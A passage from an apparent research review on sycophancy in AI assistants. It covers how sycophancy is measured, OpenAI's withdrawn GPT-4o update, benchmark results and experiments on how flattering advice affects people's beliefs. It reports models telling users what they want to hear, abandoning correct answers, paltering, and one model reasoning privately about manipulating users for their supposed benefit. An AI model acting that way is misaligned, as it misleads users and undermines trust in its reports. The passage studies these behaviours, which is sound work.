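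But the index can rise this much without the model becoming completely indifferent to the truth. Suppose the model in the example now asserts the first three statements and denies only the last. The index rises from 0.05 to 0.27, although the model still assigns a higher probability to every statement it asserts than to the one it denies. It has only lowered its threshold for saying yes. The index can't distinguish this from a model whose claims have become partly random, and the difference matters to a customer who wants to know whether a "yes" still carries information.

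The index also misses *paltering*, misleading people with literally true statements. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common after RLHF, and was associated with a larger loss to the customer than it was before RLHF. An advisor can therefore misrepresent his own estimate even if each of his claims agrees with it.

All the customers in the shopping task wanted the feature, so a model that told customers what they wanted to hear would make the same claims as one that promoted the product. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to include some customers who hoped the product lacked the feature.

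### Misreporting or being persuaded

The shopping task provides the clearest evidence here that a model's reports can differ from what it otherwise indicates is true. Conversations are harder to interpret. If a user says he thinks the answer is B and the model switches from A to B, it may still favour A but report B, or it may have taken the user's opinion as evidence. "Sycophancy" ordinarily implies insincerity, a notion that *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) argues was designed for people with motives. The paper identifies five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and says that research has neglected how people perceive it.

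Atwell and colleagues avoid claims about hidden beliefs by defining a model's belief as the probability it states. They then test whether its stated probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 40 per cent. It also says that a piece of evidence has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the evidence should raise its probability to

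(0.4 × 0.6)/(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 57 per cent.

If it instead says 75 per cent when the user favours the claim, it has moved 18 points too far by its own standards. This would be a mistake whether the model was misreporting or had been persuaded too easily, and the test can't distinguish the two because every number comes from the model's own answers. The test can also miss some sycophancy, because if the user's opinion affects the 40 per cent as well, the calculation will count part of the distortion as rational.

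If a model changes its answer because it treats the user's objection as evidence, it should give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. Suppose it takes the objection as evidence favouring the user's answer by 3 to 1. If it previously favoured its own answer by 3 to 2, it should now prefer the user's by 2 to 1, but if it favoured its own by 19 to 1, it should still prefer it by about 6 to 1. Yao and colleagues found that most models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when the user's objection named an alternative, which looks more like a habit of giving way than like weighing evidence. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues similarly found that assistants abandoned correct answers even after stating confidence above 95 per cent.

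This may not be true of every kind of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues distinguish two kinds with different origins, so evidence that a model gives way to objections may do little to explain why it follows a suggestion in the original question.

Sharma and colleagues' test with poems allows a third explanation. Every assistant could name the right poet when asked directly, but when the user named the wrong poet, the assistants often discussed the poem under that name. An assistant would be misreporting only if it recognised the mistake and left it uncorrected. It may instead have accepted the name without using what it knew about the poem.

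*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode correctly 57.8 per cent of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. So answers that look alike can come from different processes. However, some of the separation may reflect differences between the situations, since each mode responded most strongly to different inputs. The separation also doesn't show whether the model withholds a truthful estimate in any of the modes.

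Wen and colleagues tried to detect their model's faulty programs in a similar way, using a *probe* (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity). The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. Perhaps that model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the probe failed to find it.

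When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. This might be evidence of an intention to deceive, but Williams and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion about intent. The training hadn't included private reasoning, and earlier studies had found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

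Brief experiments may also end before models develop expectations about their evaluators. In the 2026 reward-seeking experiment described earlier, these expectations made a large difference only late in training.

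## Observation: what deployed assistants do

Most of the training experiments used models that nobody relied on for advice. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rewards for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what had happened in a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer account dated 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

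### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's memory of users and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the approval-weight model, w rose because a new signal rewarded approval and the signal that opposed it counted for less.

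Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. In an invented example, a base model endorses a user's mistake in 30 per cent of its answers, and the reward tilt is −0.6, so training favours corrections. At an optimisation strength of 2, the trained model endorses the mistake 11 per cent of the time. One change that raises the tilt by 0.4 increases this rate to 22 per cent, still below the base model's. Two such changes make the tilt positive and increase the rate to 39 per cent.

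Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

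The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on them even if its advice is bad. OpenAI gave less weight to its expert testers' impressions, which didn't depend on those ratings, than to the A/B results.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

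### Why the cause remains uncertain

The episode fits the theory that a larger reward for approval produces more sycophancy, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so the ratings, the memory features, the newer data or some combination may have been responsible. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. The two accounts also differ in emphasis. In its notice, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and describes user ratings as a normal part of training, while the longer account describes a new reward signal and the weakening of an old one.

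Some users, including a Reddit user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, instead blamed an earlier system prompt that had told GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI did change the prompt first. But even if the new prompt helped, that would show only that instructions can offset the effects of training, not that the old instructions had caused the problem.

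The episode doesn't show how much each change to the model contributed to its sycophancy. OpenAI could largely find out by training several copies of the model, each with one change left out, and testing them all for sycophancy. OpenAI's accounts also don't include a figure for how much more sycophantic the model became, because the company had no sycophancy test in place before the release.

### What developers have promised

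After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a release even if users liked the model. It planned to let some volunteers try models early and to take its own testers' impressions more seriously. It did not say what the new tests would measure or what result would stop a release.

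OpenAI also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training. This should help when the results of bad advice soon become clear, but it may help less with the deeply personal advice that many people now seek from ChatGPT. Someone who takes flattering advice about a quarrel with her sister may remain satisfied because she may never learn what better advice would have achieved.

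A company's written rules are weak evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of the behaviour it wants, already discouraged sycophancy when the April update went out. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the list also includes honesty and transparency. Under the revised document, models should ordinarily treat a user's instructions as the clearest sign of what the user values.

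A model can follow a user's instructions without adopting her beliefs. If she asks for the best case for her business plan, a model that writes one isn't misreporting. But when she says the plan will succeed and asks what the model thinks, following her intent should mean giving its own estimate. The harder case is a user who asks for an opinion but plainly hopes for reassurance, because she could be read as wanting either one, and they call for different answers.

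Outside tests don't always confirm a developer's claims of improvement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues note that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that tests whether models protect users' self-image when giving personal advice. Both reports could be right, because a model can stop endorsing factual errors and still avoid telling people that they behaved badly.

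*User Detection and Response Patterns* reports that user guidance from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists six warning signs of sycophancy: a subjective claim stated as fact, a reference to an expert source, a strong point of view, a request for validation, high emotional stakes and a long conversation. A benchmark that uses short, neutral exchanges would miss most of these conditions.

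### Substance and tone

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project in which Raphaël Raux, Sinan Aral, Harang Ju and Rui Zuo are measuring sycophancy in the substance of today's leading models' answers separately from sycophancy in their tone. *Numerical sycophancy* moves an answer away from the facts and closer to the user's belief. *Verbal sycophancy* consists of flattery, reassurance and a tone that makes the user feel good about the answer, whether or not it is right. After benchmarking the models, the team plans to vary both kinds, measure how far people's opinions shift, and then examine the quality of their decisions.

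In the running example, the advisor's own estimate is 6 and the user expects 10. The reply "What a sharp question! I'd say 6" flatters the user but reports the estimate accurately, so it is sycophantic only in tone. A curt "8" contains no flattery but shifts the answer toward hers, which is sycophancy in substance. A researcher could estimate the approval weight from substance alone by measuring how far the model's number moves when the user says she expects 10, provided her opinion gives the model no new information.

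There is evidence that tone and substance can change separately. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine leading models on five datasets covering advice, moral judgement and debate. Giving models information about the user made them more emotionally supportive, but the effect on their independence of judgement depended on their role. This is relevant to OpenAI's plan to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. A warmer personality need not make ChatGPT's estimates less accurate, but the developer has to measure both warmth and accuracy to know whether it does.

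### Which behaviours to count

Ye and colleagues found that 94.3 per cent of the experts they surveyed agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, though the experts disagreed about whether a deferential tone or softened criticism counts. Research has concentrated on the cases that are easiest to score. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that openly give up a correct answer in favour of a user's error, and only one covered models that quietly lower their standards or adapt their feedback to suit a user's supposed ability.

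*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposes another division, into alignment with a user's factual claims, judgements and feelings. Such distinctions matter because models that do badly on one kind of sycophancy apparently don't always do badly on the others. *PARROT* cites a benchmark by Duffy with four tests, including one for taking sides and one for accepting delusions, and the correlations between their scores were below 0.3.

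Rankings can even reverse between benchmarks. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. The SycEval ranking is weak evidence that Gemini is sycophantic, though, because it compared only three assistants, whose sycophancy rates ranged from 57 to 62 per cent, and most of what it counted as sycophancy would not worry a user.

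### How the baseline changes the rate

*SycEval* reports sycophantic behaviour in 58 per cent of cases, on questions about mathematics and medicine. After the user objected, the model changed to a correct answer in 44 per cent of cases and to an incorrect one in 15 per cent. About three quarters of the measured sycophancy therefore left the user with a better answer.

Some of those corrections may have been sycophantic, because a model that gives in to every objection will sometimes give in to a valid one. To check, one must compare how often objections changed right answers with how often they changed wrong ones. If half of the first answers were right, for example, the models gave up 29 per cent of their right answers and corrected 87 per cent of their wrong ones, which would suggest that they responded to the merits of the objections as well as to the pressure.

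Some changes of answer don't depend on the user's opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites an experiment in which the bare question "are you sure?" reversed 46 per cent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Counting every change after an objection as a response to the user's opinion will therefore include some changes that any challenge would have caused. The audit also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

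Other researchers count only questions that the model can reliably answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps a question only if the model answers it correctly both before and after the options are reordered. This excludes guesses, but the study counts the model as sycophantic on a question if at least one wrong opinion changes its answer. If three wrong opinions each had an independent 20 per cent chance of changing the answer, the model would count as sycophantic on 49 per cent of questions. Rates also rose when the user gave the opinion over several rounds of conversation instead of one.

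Questions of opinion need a different baseline. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a widely used measure, the rate at which a model agrees with users' stated opinions. If users were evenly divided, a model with fixed views would agree with half of them and score 50 per cent without deferring to anyone.

*PARROT* shows how much a model's baseline answers can matter, even on factual questions. It tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, asking each question first plainly and then with a supposed expert confidently endorsing a particular wrong answer. Its main measure, the follow rate, is the share of questions on which the model gave that wrong answer the second time. This can include questions on which the model had already chosen the same wrong answer the first time, but the breakdown of responses makes it possible to remove those cases.

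| Model | Gave the expert's wrong answer | Switched to it after the expert spoke | Share of its correct answers that it gave up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 70.7% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

GPT-5 gave the expert's wrong answer to 47 questions, but it had already given that answer to 35 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched about twice as often as GPT-4.1, although the two look almost equally sycophantic in the first column. All of these models are more than a year old.

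The last two columns still treat every switch as a fault. Atwell and colleagues propose a standard under which an experienced physician's confident opinion is evidence, so a model that was unsure of its answer should sometimes accept that opinion. GPT-4 deferred much more than this standard could justify, assigning an average probability of about 95 per cent to the wrong answers it adopted, compared with 87 per cent for its own correct answers.

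The format and difficulty of the questions matter too. On 100 graduate-level science questions without answer options, GPT-5's follow rate was 14 per cent and GPT-4.1's was 27 per cent. GPT-5 still answered slightly more questions correctly with the expert's wrong suggestion (61) than without it (58).

### Law, mathematics and opinion

Cheng and Reshidi cite a contrast from *PARROT* between international law and elementary mathematics. The most striking version, 94 per cent against 43 per cent, comes from GPT-4 alone, although the paper's discussion treats similar figures as averages across all the models. The gap is much smaller in newer models.

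| Follow rate | Elementary mathematics | College mathematics | International law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 89% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

GPT-4 was nearly as easy to sway on college mathematics as on law, so the difficulty of the questions probably matters more than the subject. *PARROT* suggests that models defer more when they are less certain. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 answered 85 per cent of the international law questions correctly before the supposed expert spoke. The expert also changed with the topic, and models may defer more to an experienced lawyer than to someone who claims to be good at arithmetic.

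The verification theory, in which a company shades its model's answers to avoid scrutiny, also predicts little sycophancy on elementary mathematics, where a model is about as reliable as advertised. It can accommodate more sycophancy on law, but it doesn't easily explain the differences between models. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, accuracy without pressure rose only from 72 to 78 per cent, while the follow rate fell from 80 to 10 per cent. Such a small gain in reliability is unlikely to have changed OpenAI's incentives enough to explain that fall. A change in training is a more natural explanation, though *PARROT* can't identify which change. Multiple-choice questions also can't reveal exaggeration, which the theory predicts where people check all answers equally.

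*When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models on questions of opinion and questions with a definite answer. On politics, philosophy and research in language processing, the models tended to agree with the user's stated view. On multiple-choice questions about common sense and everyday situations, the more accurate models mostly ignored users' wrong hints.

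The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because a model that ignored the user would still agree with about 50 per cent of a balanced set of opinions, but would match a wrong hint much less often. The Mistral models agreed with about 62 per cent of users' opinions on politics and language research and 72 per cent on philosophy. If users were evenly divided, a model that always mirrored the user on some questions and gave every user the same answer on the rest would have to mirror the user on 24 per cent of questions to reach 62 per cent agreement, and on 44 per cent to reach 72 per cent.

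The results on questions with definite answers favour the simple explanation that models give weight to plausible suggestions when they are unsure. Even the weaker models followed wrong hints much less often on questions that they normally got right. In mathematics problems, hints close to the correct number misled models more than absurd ones did. In Ranaldi and Pucci's version of Sharma and colleagues' poem test, models accepted the wrong author more often if he was a poet than if he was another kind of public figure.

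The verification theory has difficulty explaining the results on opinions, because a user can't look up the correct view on a question of values. Cheng and Reshidi's model predicts that the company will exaggerate if she never checks. A reward for agreement explains the mirroring more easily. Ranaldi and Pucci found that the Falcon and Orca 2 models, which had no training on human preferences, disagreed with users significantly more often. But these models differ from the others in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause of the mirroring either.

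### What users notice

*User Detection and Response Patterns* examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Users most easily recognised flattery, such as an answer that began by calling an ordinary question excellent. Some said they had learned to skip the compliments. This helps with a sycophantic tone but does not correct an estimate skewed towards what the user wants to hear.

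Users needed something to compare an answer with to detect sycophancy in its substance. Some proposed business ideas they knew were bad, and ChatGPT approved of them. Others reworded a question to suggest the opposite view, pretended to be a different person, or put the same prompt to a rival assistant. These are informal versions of researchers' tests, which also rely on comparison. Du and colleagues observe that human flatterers often have an audience that may ridicule them, whereas an assistant usually flatters one person in private. Users partly restore that audience when they compare answers on a public forum.

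We can't tell from the forum how common sycophancy is, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to it. They also used lists of words to estimate how often each theme came up. By this rough count, 9.5 per cent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or related behaviour and 10 per cent was positive. Some people said that validation had helped them through trauma or isolation. About 8 per cent of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT less agreeable.

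People may also misremember how particular versions behaved. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable. According to OpenAI, the April update was the sycophantic one, and the company withdrew it before May.

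## Experiments on decision-makers: does sycophantic advice mislead?

A sycophantic answer does little harm if the reader discounts it properly or checks it elsewhere. Researchers have to study the people who receive the advice to find out whether they do either. Early in 2026, two theoretical papers argued that sycophantic advice could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

### False certainty in a simulated conversation

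The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people confident of outlandish beliefs, such as that they had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how this could happen. In the model, a decision-maker wants to know whether a vaccine is safe, and at first thinks it equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The vaccine is in fact safe.

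In each round of conversation, the user first states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70 per cent confident that the vaccine is safe, she says "safe" seven times in ten. The chatbot then gathers two facts, each of which favours safety with a probability of 60 per cent. If the vaccine were dangerous, that probability would be 40 per cent. With a fixed probability, called the rate of sycophancy, the chatbot replies with the claim that best supports her stated opinion, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot always picks a fact at random.

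Each report that suggests danger therefore multiplies her odds of danger by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99 per cent certain that the vaccine is dangerous. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy. She very rarely reached this false certainty with an impartial chatbot, but she did so in half of the conversations in which every reply was sycophantic.

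The table shows the chance that she ever becomes 99 per cent certain of the falsehood, under the same rules but with no time limit on the conversation.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot can only select true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

Most of the damage comes from feedback between the simulated user's opinions and the chatbot's replies. Once she is almost sure of danger, she nearly always says so, and the sycophantic replies then nearly always suggest danger. In the simulations, a chatbot that invented facts at random misled her less often than the sycophantic one at every rate, because its errors didn't depend on her opinions.

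The last column covers a safeguard that Chandra and colleagues tested, in which the chatbot can choose which true fact to mention but can't invent one. This helps because the chatbot sometimes has no fact that supports her. When she says "dangerous", there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of its two facts supports her. With five facts, the chance would be 92 per cent, and most real topics offer many more than five.

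So far, the simulated decision-maker has reasoned perfectly from the false premise that the chatbot is not sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues also simulated one who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimates from the conversation how often it is being sycophantic. Her rate of false certainty was at most about 1.5 per cent, but at many rates of sycophancy it was higher than with an impartial chatbot. If the chatbot could invent facts, the risk fell again once most replies were sycophantic, because she noticed the sycophancy. A chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous to her than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

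Bayes' rule limits these remaining errors. Her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent certain of the falsehood can't exceed 1 in 99, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she considers possible. The large effects therefore require a naive decision-maker. Small effects may still matter. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

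They also cite SycEval to suggest that real chatbots are sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time. That is much too high for this purpose, since in about three quarters of the sycophantic cases in SycEval the chatbot changed from a wrong answer to a correct one. The simulated decision-maker also has no source of information except the chatbot, whereas most people have friends, doctors and newspapers.

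### Confidence without discovery

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a chatbot that supplies examples to fit what the decision-maker currently believes. Suppose she knows that 60 per cent of the marbles in a bag are one colour and 40 per cent another, but not whether red or blue is more common. She guesses red and asks for an example. An unbiased chatbot would draw a marble from the real bag, but a sycophantic one in effect draws from an imaginary bag that matches her guess, so it shows her red 60 per cent of the time.

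A red marble raises her belief in "mostly red" from 50 to 60 per cent, and a blue one lowers it to 40. Because she guessed red, she has a 60 per cent chance of seeing a red marble, so her belief rises on average to 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 per cent. If she had guessed blue, it would have fallen on average to 48 per cent. Both guesses were equally likely, so the average belief across many people stays at 50 per cent, whatever the real bag contains.

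Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses. The examples come from the same mixture of possibilities that each person already expected, so they can't move the average belief towards the truth, but everyone still becomes more certain of some hypothesis. If people restate their current best guess in every round and the conversation goes on long enough, the share who end up certain of the truth equals the probability they gave it at the start. If they gave it 20 per cent, 80 per cent of them end up certain of a falsehood.

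They tested the idea by giving 557 people a version of a puzzle that psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

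| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on which sequences to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The sequences in the first three rows all obeyed the true rule, so a chatbot can keep people from finding the truth without giving them any false information. The chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

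That similarity doesn't show that the ordinary chatbot was trying to please. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that it may have treated a guess as a request for another example of the same kind. They also tested a chatbot instructed to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. Praise therefore seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples.

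The difference in discovery rates between people who saw sequences that fitted their guesses and people who saw sequences that contradicted them could be due to chance, but the advantage of random sequences is much clearer. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating (16 per cent, against 2 per cent in the group with fitting sequences). Even if everyone who left the random group had failed, about 25 per cent of that group would have found the rule. The change in confidence may be more important. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they had become far less sure of their wrong answers.

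### Personal conflicts

People increasingly ask chatbots about things they have done or plan to do, and nobody can look up the answers to such questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorse users' actions. They report that the models did so 49 per cent more often than humans, though the breakdown by type of prompt indicates that the difference is 49 percentage points.

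| Prompts | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 48 points |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% | 51 points |
| Statements describing harmful actions | No comparison | 47% | 47 points |

The three numbers in the last column average 49. A relative increase is meaningless when the baseline is zero, but on general advice the models endorsed users' actions about 2.2 times as often as humans did.

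Only the first row compares models with people on questions where people could have gone either way. The human rate in the second row is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts that Reddit users had condemned. In an earlier version with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the human advice came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, who may be blunter than a friend. The rates for general advice and harmful actions also leave out answers that took no explicit position, so for a typical model, the figure on general advice covers only 885 of 3,027 questions. The gap is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, and Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the ambiguous answers in other ways.

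They then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group scored on seven-point scales.

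| | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of participants in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent in the critical group. Neither a warm tone nor being told that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to participants' judgements, although they rated the advice more highly when told it came from a human.

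These experiments had no neutral condition. In the third, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.04-point difference could have arisen because approval made people surer of themselves, because condemnation made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. This makes a neutral condition harder to design, but it is still necessary. It is also unclear who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

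### Choices that moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from 30 that economists often study, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to choose immediately without advice, to talk first for a few minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or to talk first with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

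The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, when they should have moved further apart if they had taken its advice at face value. Without a chatbot, their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

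In the more sycophantic version, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the participant's leaning. The gap then shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. More sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their initial leanings, but only enough to cancel the convergence seen with the less sycophantic version. They ended up no further apart than people who had received no advice.

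The ordinary chatbot narrowed the estimated gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The only widening that reached marginal significance was in a task where participants decided how much to pay for coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with and without a correct answer.

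People's choices can converge without getting better. On the seven tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The other 23 tasks had no correct answers, so we can't tell whether choices improved. On those tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary one, but hardly changed the gap between their choices. Batista and Griffiths found a similar pattern, in which confidence rose without discovery.

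Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot. Most (82 per cent) expected people to move further apart, and only 10 per cent expected as much convergence as the experiment found. The survey had just asked about sycophancy, which may have made the researchers more pessimistic. Most of the few who predicted convergence seem to have expected flattery to backfire, but if it had, the more sycophantic chatbot would have produced more convergence.

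### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results with the model described earlier, in which a chatbot pushes its report in the direction the user leans and the user subtracts the push she expects. Suppose one user expects an investment to return 12 per cent, another expects 8 per cent, and the chatbot's signal is 9 per cent. The chatbot pushes its report up for the optimist and down for the pessimist, and each user gives equal weight to the corrected report and her own prior.

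| Actual push | Push they expect | Reports | Final estimates | Gap between them (4 before advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 and 8 | 10.5 and 8.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 and 8 | 11 and 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 and 7 | 11 and 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 and 6 | 11.5 and 7.5 | 4 |

In general,

change in gap = weight on the advice × [2 × (actual push − expected push) − initial gap].

Sycophancy that people expect therefore has no effect. The advice brings people closer together unless the unexpected part of the push is at least half the initial gap between them. In this account, the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as people expected from their experience with ChatGPT, and the other version was more sycophantic than they expected.

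The model also predicts less convergence among naive users, who underestimate the chatbot's sycophancy. As evidence, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.07 among the rest. However, the less frequent users may instead have paid less attention to the chatbot, which they also rated as less useful. If the two groups had given the advice equal weight and differed only in how much sycophancy they expected, making the chatbot more sycophantic should have widened the gap equally in both. It widened the gap by 0.24 among frequent users and by only 0.05 among the others.

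Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't seem to have discounted the advice they read. According to the 2025 version, participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the second imagined dispute, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who considered the advisor more objective.

### Why the results differ

Across the studies, more sycophantic advice left people closer to their initial views than less sycophantic advice did. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from their different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary AI advice with no advice, Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, and Batista and Griffiths compared ordinary AI advice with a fair sample of evidence. A chatbot's advice can be better than no advice and still much worse than a fair sample. In the number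 puzzle, someone without a chatbot would have seen only 2-4-6 and would probably have had little chance of finding the rule.

Ibrahim and colleagues included the missing neutral condition in an experiment where 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic group was no more likely than the neutral group to blame the other person and no less likely to consider that person's perspective. This suggests that criticism may have caused much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone isn't quite the same as being unwilling to apologise.

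Whether sycophantic advice misleads probably also depends on its subject. A chatbot has information about tax brackets that most people lack, so even its slanted advice can inform them. In a quarrel, it usually has only what the user has chosen to tell it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, people converge because both learn from the chatbot's signal. If the chatbot has no information of its own, a sophisticated user should ignore its verdict, and a naive one will move further towards what she already thought. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks, such as sharing a few dollars with a stranger, may not test this well, because they involve general considerations that a chatbot can supply and little of the user's own history. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake.

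None of these conversations was long enough to test the spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated. In their model, false certainty takes at least 12 rounds to develop. The number puzzle lasted three rounds, the discussions of real conflicts lasted eight, and the economic conversations averaged about nine messages in all. Documented cases of delusion have involved much longer conversations.

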